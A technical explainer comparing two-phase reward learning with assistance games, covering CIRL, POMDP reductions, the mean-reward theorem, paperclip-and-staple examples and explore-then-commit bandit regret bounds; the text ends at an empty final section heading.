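# Assistance compared with two-phase reward learning

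## What are two-phase reward learning and assistance?

Two-phase reward learning and assistance are two approaches in artificial intelligence and robotics to designing a machine that serves a person whose wishes it does not know in advance. A two-phase learner first finds out what the person wants and then acts on what it found. An assistant treats the person's wishes as a hidden fact about the world and learns about them while it works. Both machines may start with the same information and pursue the same end but still behave differently, mainly because they plan differently.

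A household robot has to tidy a study while its owner is at work. Papers cover the desk. The owner may want them in the filing cabinet, or the piles may have an order that only the owner understands, in which case filing them would undo a week's work. The robot can lift paper and open drawers, but it has no way to score the result.

### The parts of the problem

The standard model of a machine that acts over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set S of states (here, where the papers and the robot are) and a set A of actions. The transition function T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the reward function R(s, a) gives the reward for taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and solving an MDP means finding the policy with the highest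 expected sum of discounted rewards.

An MDP assumes that R is known, but the robot in the study doesn't know R. The usual solution is to define a family of candidate reward functions R_θ, one for each value of a reward parameter θ. In the study, θ is F if the owner wants the papers filed and P if the owner wants the piles left alone. θ can also have many more values. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) lets θ range over every possible assignment of rewards to states. The robot's belief b is a probability distribution over the values of θ, and it equals some prior before the robot gets any evidence.

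Evidence about θ comes from the person, and the robot can read it only with the help of a human model: an assumption about how someone with a given θ acts and answers. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that one formula covers demonstrations, comparisons between two options, physical corrections and even a hand reaching for the off switch. Each is a choice c from some set of options, and

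P(c | θ) ∝ exp(β · r_θ(c)),

where r_θ(c) is the reward, under θ, of the behaviour that c stands for, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random and carry no information. Bayes' rule then turns the old belief into a new one, b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(c | θ).

Suppose the robot once saw its owner put a stray letter into the cabinet. With β = 1, an owner who values filing a letter 0.85 more than dropping it on a pile will file it about 70 per cent of the time, and an owner with the opposite preference will do so about 30 per cent of the time. If the robot started at even odds, its belief in F is now 0.7.

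A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state, only observations that depend on it. A single observation is rarely enough to determine the state, so a good policy has to use the whole history of observations, or a belief that summarizes it.

### Two ways to plan

A two-phase learner receives the dynamics of the world, a set of candidate rewards with a prior over them, a model of the human, and a supply of questions or demonstrations. In the first phase, it collects answers and updates b, its belief about the reward. In the second, it computes a policy using that fixed b and carries it out. The person is not part of the environment and only provides evidence before the learner starts acting. Roboticists who build shared controls, where a person and a machine steer the same arm, call this scheme "predict, then act".

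An assistant receives nearly the same things, but the environment now has two actors, the robot and its owner. The owner walks about the study, moves papers, and answers or ignores questions, and the robot's actions affect what the owner does next. Asking a question is one of the robot's possible actions, just like opening a drawer. The output is a single policy that maps everything the robot has seen so far to its next action.

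| | Two-phase reward learning | Assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Dynamics, candidate rewards and prior, human model, questions or demonstrations | Dynamics with two actors, candidate rewards and prior, human model |
| Output | A belief about θ, then a policy that acts on it | One policy for asking, watching and working |
| Place of the human | Outside the environment | Inside the environment |
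| Belief during the work | The plan treats it as final | The plan allows for its changing |

Once the designer fixes the human model π_H(a_H | s, θ), assistance becomes an ordinary POMDP. Here a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's.

1. Let the full state be the pair (s, θ). The robot sees s and never sees θ.
2. Let θ stay constant while s changes. The human's action comes from π_H, and the next state s′ from T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R). The human has now become part of the machinery that moves the world from one state to the next.
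3. Let the robot observe s′ and a_H. Since a_H depends on θ, every human action is a clue to the hidden part of the state, and the belief changes by b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a_H | s, θ).
4. Score each step with R_θ(s, a_H, a_R).

The robot's task is then to maximise the expected discounted sum of these rewards, with θ drawn from the prior and the human's actions from π_H. Turner and colleagues define a solution this way, following earlier work by Rohin Shah and others. The objective has no separate term for learning, so the robot learns about θ only to the extent that doing so leads to more reward.

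### What the two-phase learner lacks

It would be natural to suppose that a two-phase learner goes wrong by settling on one guess about θ and forgetting its doubts. Some do, but nothing in the approach requires it. A two-phase learner may carry a full and perfectly calibrated distribution into the second phase. Its plan, though, leaves out any prospect of that distribution changing. The recursive equations for the value of a state make this plain. In the acting phase of two-phase learning,

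V_b(s) = max_a { R̄_b(s, a) + γ E[V_b(s′)] },

where R̄_b is the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by b. In assistance,

V(s, b) = max_a { E[R_θ(s, a_H, a)] + γ E[V(s′, b′)] },

with θ drawn from b and a_H from the human model. The first equation has the same b on both sides. The second has b′ on the right: it values each action partly by the belief the robot will hold afterwards.

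Plans for the acting phase can be scored with the average reward R̄_b because events in that phase don't depend on θ. A paper goes into a drawer in the same way whatever the owner wants. A plan's expected score over all the candidate rewards therefore equals its score under the average one, and the rest of the distribution doesn't affect the result. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) proved a version of this for a robot that learns from a human and then works alone, showing that its best policy is the one that is optimal for the mean θ. This no longer holds if the human is still in the environment, because the human's actions and answers depend on θ.

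Suppose that filing the papers in the study is worth +10 under F and −10 under P, and leaving them is worth 0 under both. It is nine in the morning, and the robot's belief in F is 0.7. The owner comes home at six and will answer a question truthfully, but asking has a reward of −1 because it bothers the owner. A two-phase robot that has finished its learning phase files the papers, because filing has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4 and leaving them has a value of 0. An assistant with the same belief can also do other things until six, ask whether to file the papers, and file them only if the answer is yes. Ignoring discounting, that plan is worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If the designer extended the learning phase until six, the two-phase robot would ask too, but it would get none of the day's other work done in the meantime. Separating the phases loses nothing in some problems, roughly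 those in which everything the human can tell the robot arrives before there is anything to do.

A robot that kept updating its belief during the second phase would do better than one that stopped. But it would still choose each action as if its current belief would never change, so it would still file the papers at nine.

### Where the comparison came from

Two-phase learning grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell defined in 2000 as the problem of finding the reward function that an actor is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour. Later work learned rewards from a much wider range of evidence than demonstrations. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) turned the general approach into a research programme in which a system first learns a reward function from interaction with the user and then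 optimises it.

The other line of work began separately, with software assistants. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) defined the hidden-goal MDP, which Fern and colleagues had first published in 2007. A user picks a goal from a finite set, such as a dish to cook or a folder to open, and the assistant sees the world and the user's actions but never the goal. This amounts to a set of MDPs with the same states, one per goal. The model includes the user's policy, which need not be optimal, so it is already the reduction given above, with the goal in place of θ.

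Hadfield-Menell and colleagues started from IRL and identified two problems with it. The first is that a robot could adopt a person's reward as its own, so that after watching people reach for coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of bringing it to them. This is easy to fix. The harder problem is that IRL assumes the person performs the task efficiently, as if unobserved, which is a poor way to teach. They proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows θ. Later authors call it an assistance game. The human in this game chooses a policy, whereas the user in the hidden-goal model follows a fixed one.

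A small example of theirs shows what this changes. A human makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, a human who considers only her own output makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth 1.00. But the robot then infers that she strongly prefers staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50, which more than makes up for the 0.02 she loses on her own output. In the best joint policy, she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while a human demonstrating in isolation would do so only when θ is exactly 1/2.

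The game is two-phase, with a learning phase followed by a working phase. Teaching makes the learning phase more informative, but in the working phase the robot plans with a belief it no longer updates. Whether the human teaches and whether the robot plans to learn are therefore separate questions, though both tend to be called assistance.

When the human chooses her own policy, reducing the problem to a POMDP takes more work, because there is no fixed π_H to build into the dynamics. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagined a coordinator who sees whatever both players see, and who gives the robot an action and the human a table listing what to do for each θ. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP whose hidden states are again pairs of s and θ, so some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. The drawback is the large number of actions. With three human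 actions and ten values of θ, the coordinator already has 59,049 tables to choose from at every step.

A block-building example in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) shows how much the outcome depends on the robot's model of the human. The human wants one of two shapes. Placing the next block at the side is the only good move for the first shape and one of two equally good moves for the second. A robot that assumes the human is perfectly efficient and ignores the robot will treat a side placement as twice as likely if the human wants the first shape. If the human does want the first shape but the robot's initial belief in it was 0.25, that belief rises only to 0.4. The robot then builds the second shape, and the human has no action that can prevent this. A robot that assumes the human picks moves in order to be understood can work out the right shape from the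 same placement.

The formal statement has otherwise changed little since 2016. Lazarski and Fisac let the human move before the robot in each round, whereas both move at once in the original. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the human's preference differ from round to round, which the original rules out.

Rohin Shah and colleagues compared assistance directly with reward learning in "Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning" (2020). *AssistanceZero* (2025) cites it alongside papers by Fern and by Hadfield-Menell as a source for assistance games, though the 2020 paper did not introduce the model. In a TalkRL podcast interview, *DeepMind Research Scientist Dr. Rohin Shah on Value Alignment*, Shah said the paper's purpose was to explain why models that others had already proposed were good ones. He described a reward learner as having one module that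 works out what people want and another that acts on the result, with no other interaction between them. An assistant does both in a single module, so its plans can include learning something later and can depend on what it learns. Shah was describing how a finished system reasons, not how it is trained. In his view, training on human feedback could produce either kind.

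## When does learning the reward first lose nothing?

The robot in the study scored 2 points less by filing the papers at nine than it would have by waiting to ask its owner. In some problems, two-phase learning does as well as assistance, but it never does better if the assistant plans optimally and both designs use the same human model.

### An assistant can copy any two-phase plan

In the assistance game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot's policy can be any function from the history so far (every state, human action and robot action) to the robot's next action. A two-phase strategy is one such function. For the first N steps it returns a question, which may depend on earlier answers. From step N onwards it returns the action that a planner would choose in the current state, given the belief b that those answers produced. It ignores the human's actions after step N, but a policy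 doesn't have to use the whole history.

Two-phase strategies are therefore a subset of the policies open to an assistant, and the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset:

max V(π) over all policies ≥ max V(π) over two-phase policies.

The same is true of a robot that keeps updating its belief while it works but ignores future updates when it plans, since its behaviour is also a function of the history. The argument gives the direction of the gap but not its size.

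It also applies only to V(π), which is an average over the prior on θ, and for a particular θ the two-phase robot may well do better. If the owner wants the papers filed, the robot that files at nine earns 10 and the assistant that asks first earns 9. The assistant makes up for this when the owner wants the piles left alone, because it then loses 1 while the other robot loses 10.

Both designs must also face the same penalties. Suppose a two-phase robot can question its owner in a showroom before delivery, without penalty, while an assistant has to start in the study without that chance. The two-phase robot may do better, but only because the two face different problems. If the assistant can also use the showroom, the inequality holds again.

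The condition about the human model matters most in practice. V(π) is the value that a policy would have if people behaved as the model predicts. Suppose the owner comes home tired and answers yes or no at random. The assistant, which expects a truthful answer, loses 1 by asking and then files half the time regardless of what the owner wants, for an average value of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. The robot that filed at nine still gets 4. Errors in the model can also badly distort what is learned. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Hong and others that, when actions are continuous, an arbitrarily small error in the human model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. Both designs are vulnerable to this, but the assistant is probably more so, because it uses the model to plan around what the human will do next as well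 as to interpret what the human has done.

### Two restrictions that turn assistance into reward learning

Rohin Shah and colleagues showed that reward learning is equivalent to assistance in problems that are both "two-phase" and "communicative". Shah said on TalkRL that both terms have technical definitions but mean roughly what one would expect.

Turner and colleagues, following Shah's group, call an assistance problem communicative if the human's choice of action has no effect on how the world changes. The human can talk, point or press a button but cannot move a sheet of paper. In Turner's version the reward depends only on the state, so the human's action cannot directly change the reward either. A problem is two-phase if, after some fixed step, the robot starts to act and can no longer ask questions, and the human supplies no more evidence.

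A problem can have either property without the other. The paperclips-and-staples game is two-phase but not communicative, because the items the human makes to show her preference also count towards the reward. Turner and colleagues study a game that is communicative but not two-phase. The human announces the whole reward function at a random time, and the robot has to act before then. One of their examples is a restaurant whose cooks must prepare before any customer has ordered.

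Converting reward learning to assistance starts from a world with dynamics T, a set of candidate rewards with a prior, N questions to ask, and a human model P(answer | question, θ).

1. Add a counter to the state, starting at 0.
2. While the counter is below N, let the robot's only actions be the questions. The world stays in its starting state, every reward is 0, and each answer raises the counter by one.
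3. Once the counter reaches N, replace the questions with the robot's ordinary actions, and let T and R_θ apply. The human now has only one action, which is to do nothing, so the robot learns nothing from it.

Any policy for this game consists of a rule for asking followed by a rule for acting, so it is a two-phase strategy. Its score is γ^N times its score in the original problem, because the rewards begin N steps later. That factor is the same for every policy, so the optimal policy does not change.

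The opposite direction starts from an assistance problem with both properties. The robot's actions in the first phase become the questions, the human's actions become the answers, and the human policy π_H becomes the human model. Because the human cannot change the environment, the answers affect only the robot's belief. The robot gets no evidence in the second phase, so b′ always equals b in the assistance equation for V(s, b). The equation therefore reduces to the one for the acting phase of two-phase learning. The solution is a belief and a plan that treats the belief as final, which is what a reward learner produces.

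The equivalence is between problems and their best solutions, so it doesn't cover every method called reward learning. The matching reward learner has to choose its questions for their effect on the plan that follows. A learner that instead asks whatever most reduces its uncertainty about θ is solving a different problem, and it can lose points even in a problem with both properties.

### Planning on the average reward

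A robot that will learn nothing more does best to plan for the mean θ, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed by extending a 2007 result of Ramachandran and Amir. Schwarzer and colleagues give a full proof of a more general version, and most of it fits in one line. Let R be the unknown reward function, R̄ its mean under the robot's belief, and S_t the state at time t. For any policy π,

E_R[ E_π[ Σ γ^t R(S_t) ] ] = E_π[ Σ γ^t E_R[R(S_t)] ] = E_π[ Σ γ^t R̄(S_t) ].

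The left side is the average score of π over all the candidate rewards, and the right side is the score of π under the average reward. If the two are equal for every policy, the same policy maximises both. The first equality needs justification because it swaps the order of two averages. Schwarzer and colleagues justify the swap by requiring bounded rewards, and either a discount factor below 1 or episodes that end. The swap also requires that the states π passes through do not depend on R, which is true by construction in their setting.

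The proof uses the mean reward function, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state their theorem for the mean θ. The reward function at the mean θ equals the mean reward function when the reward is linear in θ, as it is when each θ is a list of weights on features of the state. Otherwise the two can differ greatly. Suppose the owner of the study keeps tax papers in drawer 1 or drawer 3, with equal probability, and θ is the number of the drawer. The mean θ is 2, so a robot that plans for it will put the papers in the one drawer where the owner certainly doesn't want them. The mean reward function gives drawers 1 and 3 half a point each and drawer 2 nothing, so a robot that plans with it will choose drawer 1 or 3, which is the best it can do. The problem does not arise for Turner and colleagues, whose θ is the reward function itself.

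A two-phase robot therefore needs only the mean reward function, R̄, in the second phase, not its whole belief. Schwarzer and colleagues use this in a method that trains a network to predict a state's reward from human behaviour, using examples from tasks with known rewards. A network trained on squared error tends towards the mean of what it predicts, so its output approaches R̄ given enough data, a flexible enough network and examples that cover the states that matter. The policy that maximises this output then approaches the best of the policies that will learn nothing more. Schwarzer and colleagues describe their setting as a two-phase assistance game and leave repeated interaction out of scope.

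### Paperclips and staples, worked through

In the paperclips-and-staples game, the reward is linear in θ (θ for a paperclip, 1 − θ for a staple), so the robot needs only the mean of its belief about θ to choose its actions. Its prior on θ is uniform between 0 and 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a human who makes two staples if θ is below 1/3, two paperclips if it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. After seeing her choice, the robot has a uniform belief over the corresponding third of the range.

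If she makes two staples, the mean θ is 1/6, so a staple is worth 5/6 on average. That makes 90 staples worth 75 on average, while 50 of each are worth 50 whatever θ is. The other cases work the same way. The last column gives the average value if the robot could learn θ exactly before choosing.

| Human makes | θ lies in | Mean θ | 90 staples | 50 of each | 90 paperclips | Best choice with θ known |
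|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 0 to 1/3 | 1/6 | **75** | 50 | 15 | 75 |
| One of each | 1/3 to 2/3 | 1/2 | 45 | **50** | 45 | 53.3 |
| Two paperclips | 2/3 to 1 | 5/6 | 15 | 50 | **75** | 75 |

The last column depends on which option is best at each θ. Making 90 staples beats making 50 of each when 90(1 − θ) > 50, which means θ < 4/9. By symmetry, making 90 paperclips is best when θ > 5/9. Every θ in the lowest third is below 4/9, so the robot would make staples whatever the true value in that range. Learning θ exactly therefore adds nothing, even though the robot is still quite unsure about it.

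If the human makes one of each, θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, and knowing it exactly would still help the robot. The interval splits into three equal parts at 4/9 and 5/9. Staples are best in the lowest part and paperclips in the highest, and each is worth 55 on average there. In the middle part, 50 of each is best and is worth 50. The average is (55 + 50 + 55) / 3 = 53.3, which is 3.3 points more than the robot would get by making 50 of each throughout the interval.

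In the same example, a reward learner that chose the signal with the most information about θ would pick the worst of these three. A split into equal thirds conveys 1.58 bits, the most possible for a three-way signal, and earns the robot 66.7 on average. A split at 4/9 and 5/9 conveys 1.39 bits and earns 67.8, as much as knowing θ exactly. The answer to "Do you prefer staples?" conveys one bit and earns 67.5.

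### Conditions for losing nothing

Take a communicative problem, so that the human only supplies information. Separating learning from acting costs nothing if the learning phase meets three conditions:

- It is free: questions cost no reward, and no time passes while the robot asks them.
- It ends before the robot has to take any action that matters.
- When it ends, one plan is the best plan for every θ that the robot still considers possible.

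These conditions are enough because they let the two-phase robot do as well as a robot that knows θ from the start. No assistant can beat the robot that already knows θ, since that robot follows the best policy for each θ. The two-phase robot also ends up with the best plan for the true θ, and it loses no reward and misses no opportunities while learning. The best assistant therefore does no better than the two-phase robot and, by the containment argument, no worse.

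A robot can check the last condition by calculating Bayesian regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan for each reward function, averaged over the robot's belief. According to a lemma in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the plan that is optimal for the mean reward has the lowest Bayesian regret, and if that regret is zero, the plan is optimal for every reward function still possible. In the paperclips game, this regret is 0 in the outer thirds and 3.3 in the middle third. In each third, it equals the value of knowing θ exactly.

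This condition is stronger than necessary. Learning the reward first loses nothing as long as no evidence the robot could actually obtain would change its plan. Suppose that in the middle third the robot can ask which item the human prefers, and she answers correctly with probability p. If she says staples, the robot's mean θ becomes 7/12 − p/6. This is below 4/9, the point at which the robot should switch to 90 staples, only if p is greater than 5/6. An answer that is right 80 per cent of the time therefore has no value here, even though it is evidence about θ. If no evidence is available, the assistant makes 50 of each, like the two-phase robot, and neither can gain the 3.3 points.

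**Questions that reduce the reward.** Suppose that asking for the exact value of θ takes 2 points off the reward, and that knowing it adds 3.3 points in the middle third. A two-phase robot can still ask there, gain 1.3 points overall and match the assistant. It falls behind when it must ask before it knows whether it will need the answer. If the order for office supplies comes only half the time, asking first loses 2 points for an average gain of 1.7, so the two-phase robot shouldn't ask. An assistant can wait and ask only if the order comes, which gains 0.7 points on average.

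Asking questions first also delays useful work. With a discount factor of 0.95, spending ten steps on questions reduces the value of everything that follows to about 60 per cent. An assistant could use those steps for work that is useful whatever θ turns out to be. In Shah's example from TalkRL, it can make a pie crust before the owner has chosen the filling. The factor γ^N was harmless in the conversion above only because it applied to every policy there.

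**Answers that come too late.** Suppose, again in the middle third, that the robot has to choose a machine on Monday and the human will tell it θ on Tuesday, when production starts. A machine that makes 50 of each costs nothing extra. A convertible machine, which the robot can set on Tuesday to any of the three outputs, costs 1. A robot that plans with the mean reward doesn't buy the convertible machine, because it expects to make 50 of each either way and would get only 49. An assistant buys it and gets 53.3 − 1 = 52.3 on average.

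Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this for their game with the delayed announcement. The value of the robot's behaviour before the announcement is the sum of two terms: the mean reward it collects while it waits, and the average value, over the possible reward functions, of its position when the announcement comes. If the announcement comes at the start, the robot never uses its waiting policy, so any policy will do. If it never comes, only the mean reward counts. Two-phase planning is right in both cases, but it leaves out the second term when the announcement comes somewhere in between.

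They also work out the case in which the announcement comes with the same probability p at every step. The best waiting policy is then the solution of an ordinary MDP with the reward

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E_R[V*_R(s)]

and the discount factor (1 − p)γ, where V*_R(s) is the value of state s to a robot that knows the reward is R. At p = 0 this is the mean-reward problem again. As p grows, the waiting robot should care more about where it will be standing when the news arrives.

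**Learning that stops too soon.** A robot that ends its learning phase after the human's first choice makes 50 of each in the middle third, even if asking one more question, without penalty, would have raised the value to 53.3. A longer learning phase solves this if the evidence exists before the work begins, but often it doesn't. For example, the owner of the study may not know how she feels about the filing until she sees the first pile go into the cabinet, in which case asking her beforehand would not help.

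**A human who acts.** If the problem isn't communicative, the two-phase robot can lose reward even when it has nothing left to learn. Suppose the robot in the middle third can also leave the human enough wire for 90 items, which she will bend into whichever kind she prefers. A robot that plans with the mean θ of 1/2 values 90 items of either kind at 45, so it makes 50 of each, which is worth 50. But the human knows θ. She will make staples if it is below 1/2 and paperclips if it is above, so leaving her the wire is worth 90 × 7/12 = 52.5 on average. The robot could gain the extra 2.5 without learning θ if it planned for how her actions depend on θ. The proof of the mean-reward theorem fails here because what happens to the wire now depends on the reward.

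### Teaching a robot that learns first

All of these conditions depend on how the human behaves during the learning phase. Lazarski and Fisac point out that in an assistance game the robot's new belief depends on the human's whole policy as well as on the action the robot saw. For example, a human might make one paperclip and one staple. If she is following the policy in the table above, θ could be anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, and knowing it exactly is worth 3.3. If she considers only her own output, she would do this only at θ = 1/2, so the robot has nothing left to learn.

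Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove their Theorem 3, that an expert's demonstration is not always the best one. The gain from teaching is small here. Counting her own two items, the expert's policy is worth 69 on average, and the best policy is worth about 69.3. Making one of each across the whole middle third is worth only 68.1, less than the expert's policy.

The difference was clearer in a simulated navigation task, in which a human steers a robot around a grid and the robot then navigates on its own from a random starting point. An expert heads for the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little except where that spot is. A teaching demonstration also visits the other valuable areas. Over 500 randomly chosen reward functions, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot had significantly lower regret after teaching demonstrations than after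 expert ones. Teaching worked best when the robot expected the human to be only moderately good at the task. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration. If a robot expects perfection, many values of θ predict the same path, so the human can't show it which of them is correct.

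## How large can the loss from separating learning and acting be?

No single limit applies to every problem. The loss equals the value of the information and the time that the two-phase plan leaves unused, and both can grow with the stakes. In the study example, let filing the papers be worth K under F and −K under P, and let the day's other jobs, which the robot can only do before six, be worth W in total. The belief in F is still 0.7. If K is above 10/3, so that asking the owner at six is worth the penalty of 1, the best values are

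two-phase: max(0.4K + W, 0.7K − 1)

assistant: 0.7K − 1 + W

The two-phase robot must give up either the answer or the other jobs, so the loss is the smaller of 0.3K − 1 and W. With K = 10 and W = 5, the loss is 2, as before. With K = 1,000 and W = 500, it is 299, and increasing both K and W can make it arbitrarily large.

In any one problem, the loss is at most the average amount by which a robot that knows θ from the start outperforms the two-phase plan. To say more, theorists fix the scale of the rewards and study how the loss grows with the number of steps, T.

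### Explore, then commit

The most precise results come from the multi-armed bandit, in which an agent chooses T times among options ("arms") that give random rewards with unknown means. Regret is the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm every time. With two arms whose means differ by a gap Δ, regret is Δ times the expected number of times the agent chooses the worse arm.

An explore-then-commit agent alternates between the two arms until a stopping rule ends the test, then takes the apparent winner for the rest of the time. A company does this when it shows visitors two versions of a website for a week and then keeps one. A fully sequential agent never commits. The standard example is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, which scores each arm by its average payoff plus a bonus that is larger the less often the agent has tried that arm. The agent always takes the arm with the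 highest score, so it keeps returning to the apparently worse arm, at longer and longer intervals.

Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016), in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies*, worked out how much commitment increases regret when payoffs are Gaussian with variance 1. For large T, the lowest achievable regret is about C · log(T)/Δ, where the constant C depends on the type of strategy. The numbers in brackets are the values of this formula for T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.5.

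| | Test of fixed length, then commit | Test that stops on the evidence, then commit | Fully sequential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap unknown | no suitable length | 4 (74) | 2 (37) |
| Gap known | 4 (74) | 1 (18) | 1/2 (9) |

Commitment thus doubles the regret, whether or not the agent knows the gap. Balsubramani (2026) rederived the lower bounds for the committing strategies in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* and got the same constants.

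The factor of two comes from the evidence that each strategy gets without incurring regret. If a rival hypothesis puts an arm's mean a distance d from its true value, each try of that arm adds d²/2, on average, to the log-likelihood ratio against that hypothesis. A wrong commitment can add as much as ΔT to the regret, so the agent needs the probability of one to be around 1/T, which requires a log-likelihood ratio of about log T.

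- **Fully sequential, gap unknown.** The agent takes the better arm nearly all the time, at no cost, and so learns its mean very precisely. The only rival left is that the worse arm is really slightly better than this, which is a shift of Δ. Each try of the worse arm adds Δ²/2 and costs Δ. The agent needs 2 log(T)/Δ² tries, at a total cost of 2 log(T)/Δ.
- **Explore-then-commit, gap unknown.** The agent has tried both arms equally often when it commits, so either mean could be off. In the rival that is hardest to exclude, both means lie almost at their midpoint, with the order just reversed. Each mean has then shifted by only Δ/2. A pair of tries adds Δ²/4 and costs Δ, so the total is 4 log(T)/Δ.

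If the agent knows the gap Δ, it only needs to rule out alternatives with the same gap. The sequential agent must rule out that the worse arm is really Δ above the better one, a shift of 2Δ, while the committing agent must rule out that the two arms are swapped. The same arithmetic then gives constants of 1/2 for the sequential agent and 1 for the committing agent. A test of fixed length loses four times as much as the best committing strategy because it doesn't stop early when the evidence is already clear.

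These constants hold in the limit of large T, and the regret at a given horizon can be much lower. For a test of n tries per arm, the regret is exactly Δn + (Δ/2)(T − 2n) · erfc(Δ√n/2), where erfc is the complementary error function. With T = 10,000 and Δ = 0.5, the best n is 71 and the regret is about 43, well below 74. In simulations by Garivier and colleagues with Δ = 0.2, the strategies ranked as predicted at long horizons. At short horizons, the committing strategy for an unknown gap did very well, and it fell behind only once TΔ² was much larger than 10.

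The lower bounds assume that the agent explores by taking the arms in turn, since otherwise a UCB agent whose exploration phase never ends would formally count as explore-then-commit. The relative penalty can shrink when there are more arms. If ten arms include one best arm and nine equally bad ones, a well-designed committing strategy has at most a third more regret than the best sequential one, to leading order. Garivier and colleagues conjecture that the factor returns to two when two arms are much better than the others.

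The agent doesn't control the gap, so its worst-case regret also matters. An agent that uses the evidence to decide when to stop exploring and commit has regret of order √T at most, whatever the gap, and so does a good sequential agent. An agent that fixes n in advance without knowing the gap does worse. If the gap is close to 1, exploration adds about n to its regret. If the gap is around 1/√n, it often commits to the wrong arm, which adds about T/√n. The best choice is n ≈ T^(2/3), which balances the two and gives regret of order T^(2/3). For T = 10,000, T^(2/3) is about 464 and √T is 100.

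### When working teaches nothing

The sequential agent does better because every payoff it collects is also evidence. This advantage disappears if acting produces no evidence. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies a bandit in which the agent sees a payoff only if it pays a fee c. Telling apart two arms whose mean payoffs differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each observation loses at most Δ in payoff, so the total loss from learning is about 1/Δ, while the loss from never learning is about TΔ over T rounds. These losses are equal at Δ = 1/√T, where both are √T. With a fee, the loss from learning is about c/Δ², and the two losses balance at a regret of order T^(2/3).

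No strategy avoids this higher rate. The best strategy queries for a while and then stops for good, so learning first is the right structure here. An agent that skips a query has the same information one step later but less time left to use it, so a query that was not worth the fee before cannot become worth it.

Chen and Al Kontar (2025), in *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies*, found the same rate in a more practical problem. A factory chooses which tests to run on each bolt before passing or rejecting it, and must learn how the test results are related. If it skips tests on a bolt, it never learns whether its decision was right. Regret must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), and explore-then-commit achieves that rate up to logarithmic factors.

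### An assistant does not see the payoffs

The factor of two does not carry over directly to assistants, because these bandit agents see the payoffs of their choices, whereas an assistant sees only what the human does. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) studied the assistant's situation in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*. In each round the human asks for an arm, the robot decides which arm to take, and only the human sees the payoff.

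The problem is easier than an ordinary bandit if the human already knows what she wants but sometimes asks for the wrong arm. The robot only has to take the arm she has asked for most often, and its expected regret stays finite however long the game lasts. For example, if there are two arms whose mean rewards differ by 0.5 and she asks for the better one 70 per cent of the time, the bound on expected regret proved by Chan and colleagues is 6.0. The exact value is about 1.3 if the robot breaks ties at random.

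A two-phase robot can do much worse in relative terms. Suppose it carries out her requests while it learns, losing an average of 0.15 a round, and commits when one arm is far enough ahead. For T = 10,000, the best margin for committing is 11 requests, and the expected regret is about 4.6. For a million rounds the expected regret is about 6.7, and it keeps growing with log T, while the regret of a robot that keeps learning from her requests stays at 1.3. The ratio between the two regrets therefore has no upper limit, though the amounts are small. Because she keeps making requests whatever the robot does, the better robot only needs to keep counting them and does not need to plan its learning.

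The problem is harder if the human is still finding out what she likes, like someone trying different arrangements of a desk. Chan and colleagues show that assisting her is at least as hard as an ordinary bandit, because the robot can't learn more from her requests than it would from the payoffs, so regret must again grow at least as fast as log T. If she always asks for whatever has looked best so far and the robot always takes her most frequent request, both can settle on the worse arm permanently, and regret then grows in proportion to T. A good robot first shows her the options, then watches what she asks for, and then acts on it.

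Her requests can sometimes carry as much information as the payoffs. Suppose every payoff is 0 or 1, and she asks for the same arm again after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. If she chose the arms alone, she would keep losing a fixed share of the payoff. But the robot can infer every payoff from her next request, so it can run any bandit strategy and match the best possible regret. Committing early should then increase its regret about as much as it would a bandit agent's, although the constants above are for Gaussian payoffs.

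*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated game in which the assistant observes the shared reward of each round but never the preference behind it. Over T rounds, the paper's algorithms fall short of 63 per cent of the best joint policy's reward by an amount that grows as T^(3/4), or as √T if the human and assistant agree on a code in advance, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without the code, the two have to learn each other's conventions as well as the payoffs, whereas a single agent in a bandit only has to learn the payoffs.

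### Dual control and certainty equivalence

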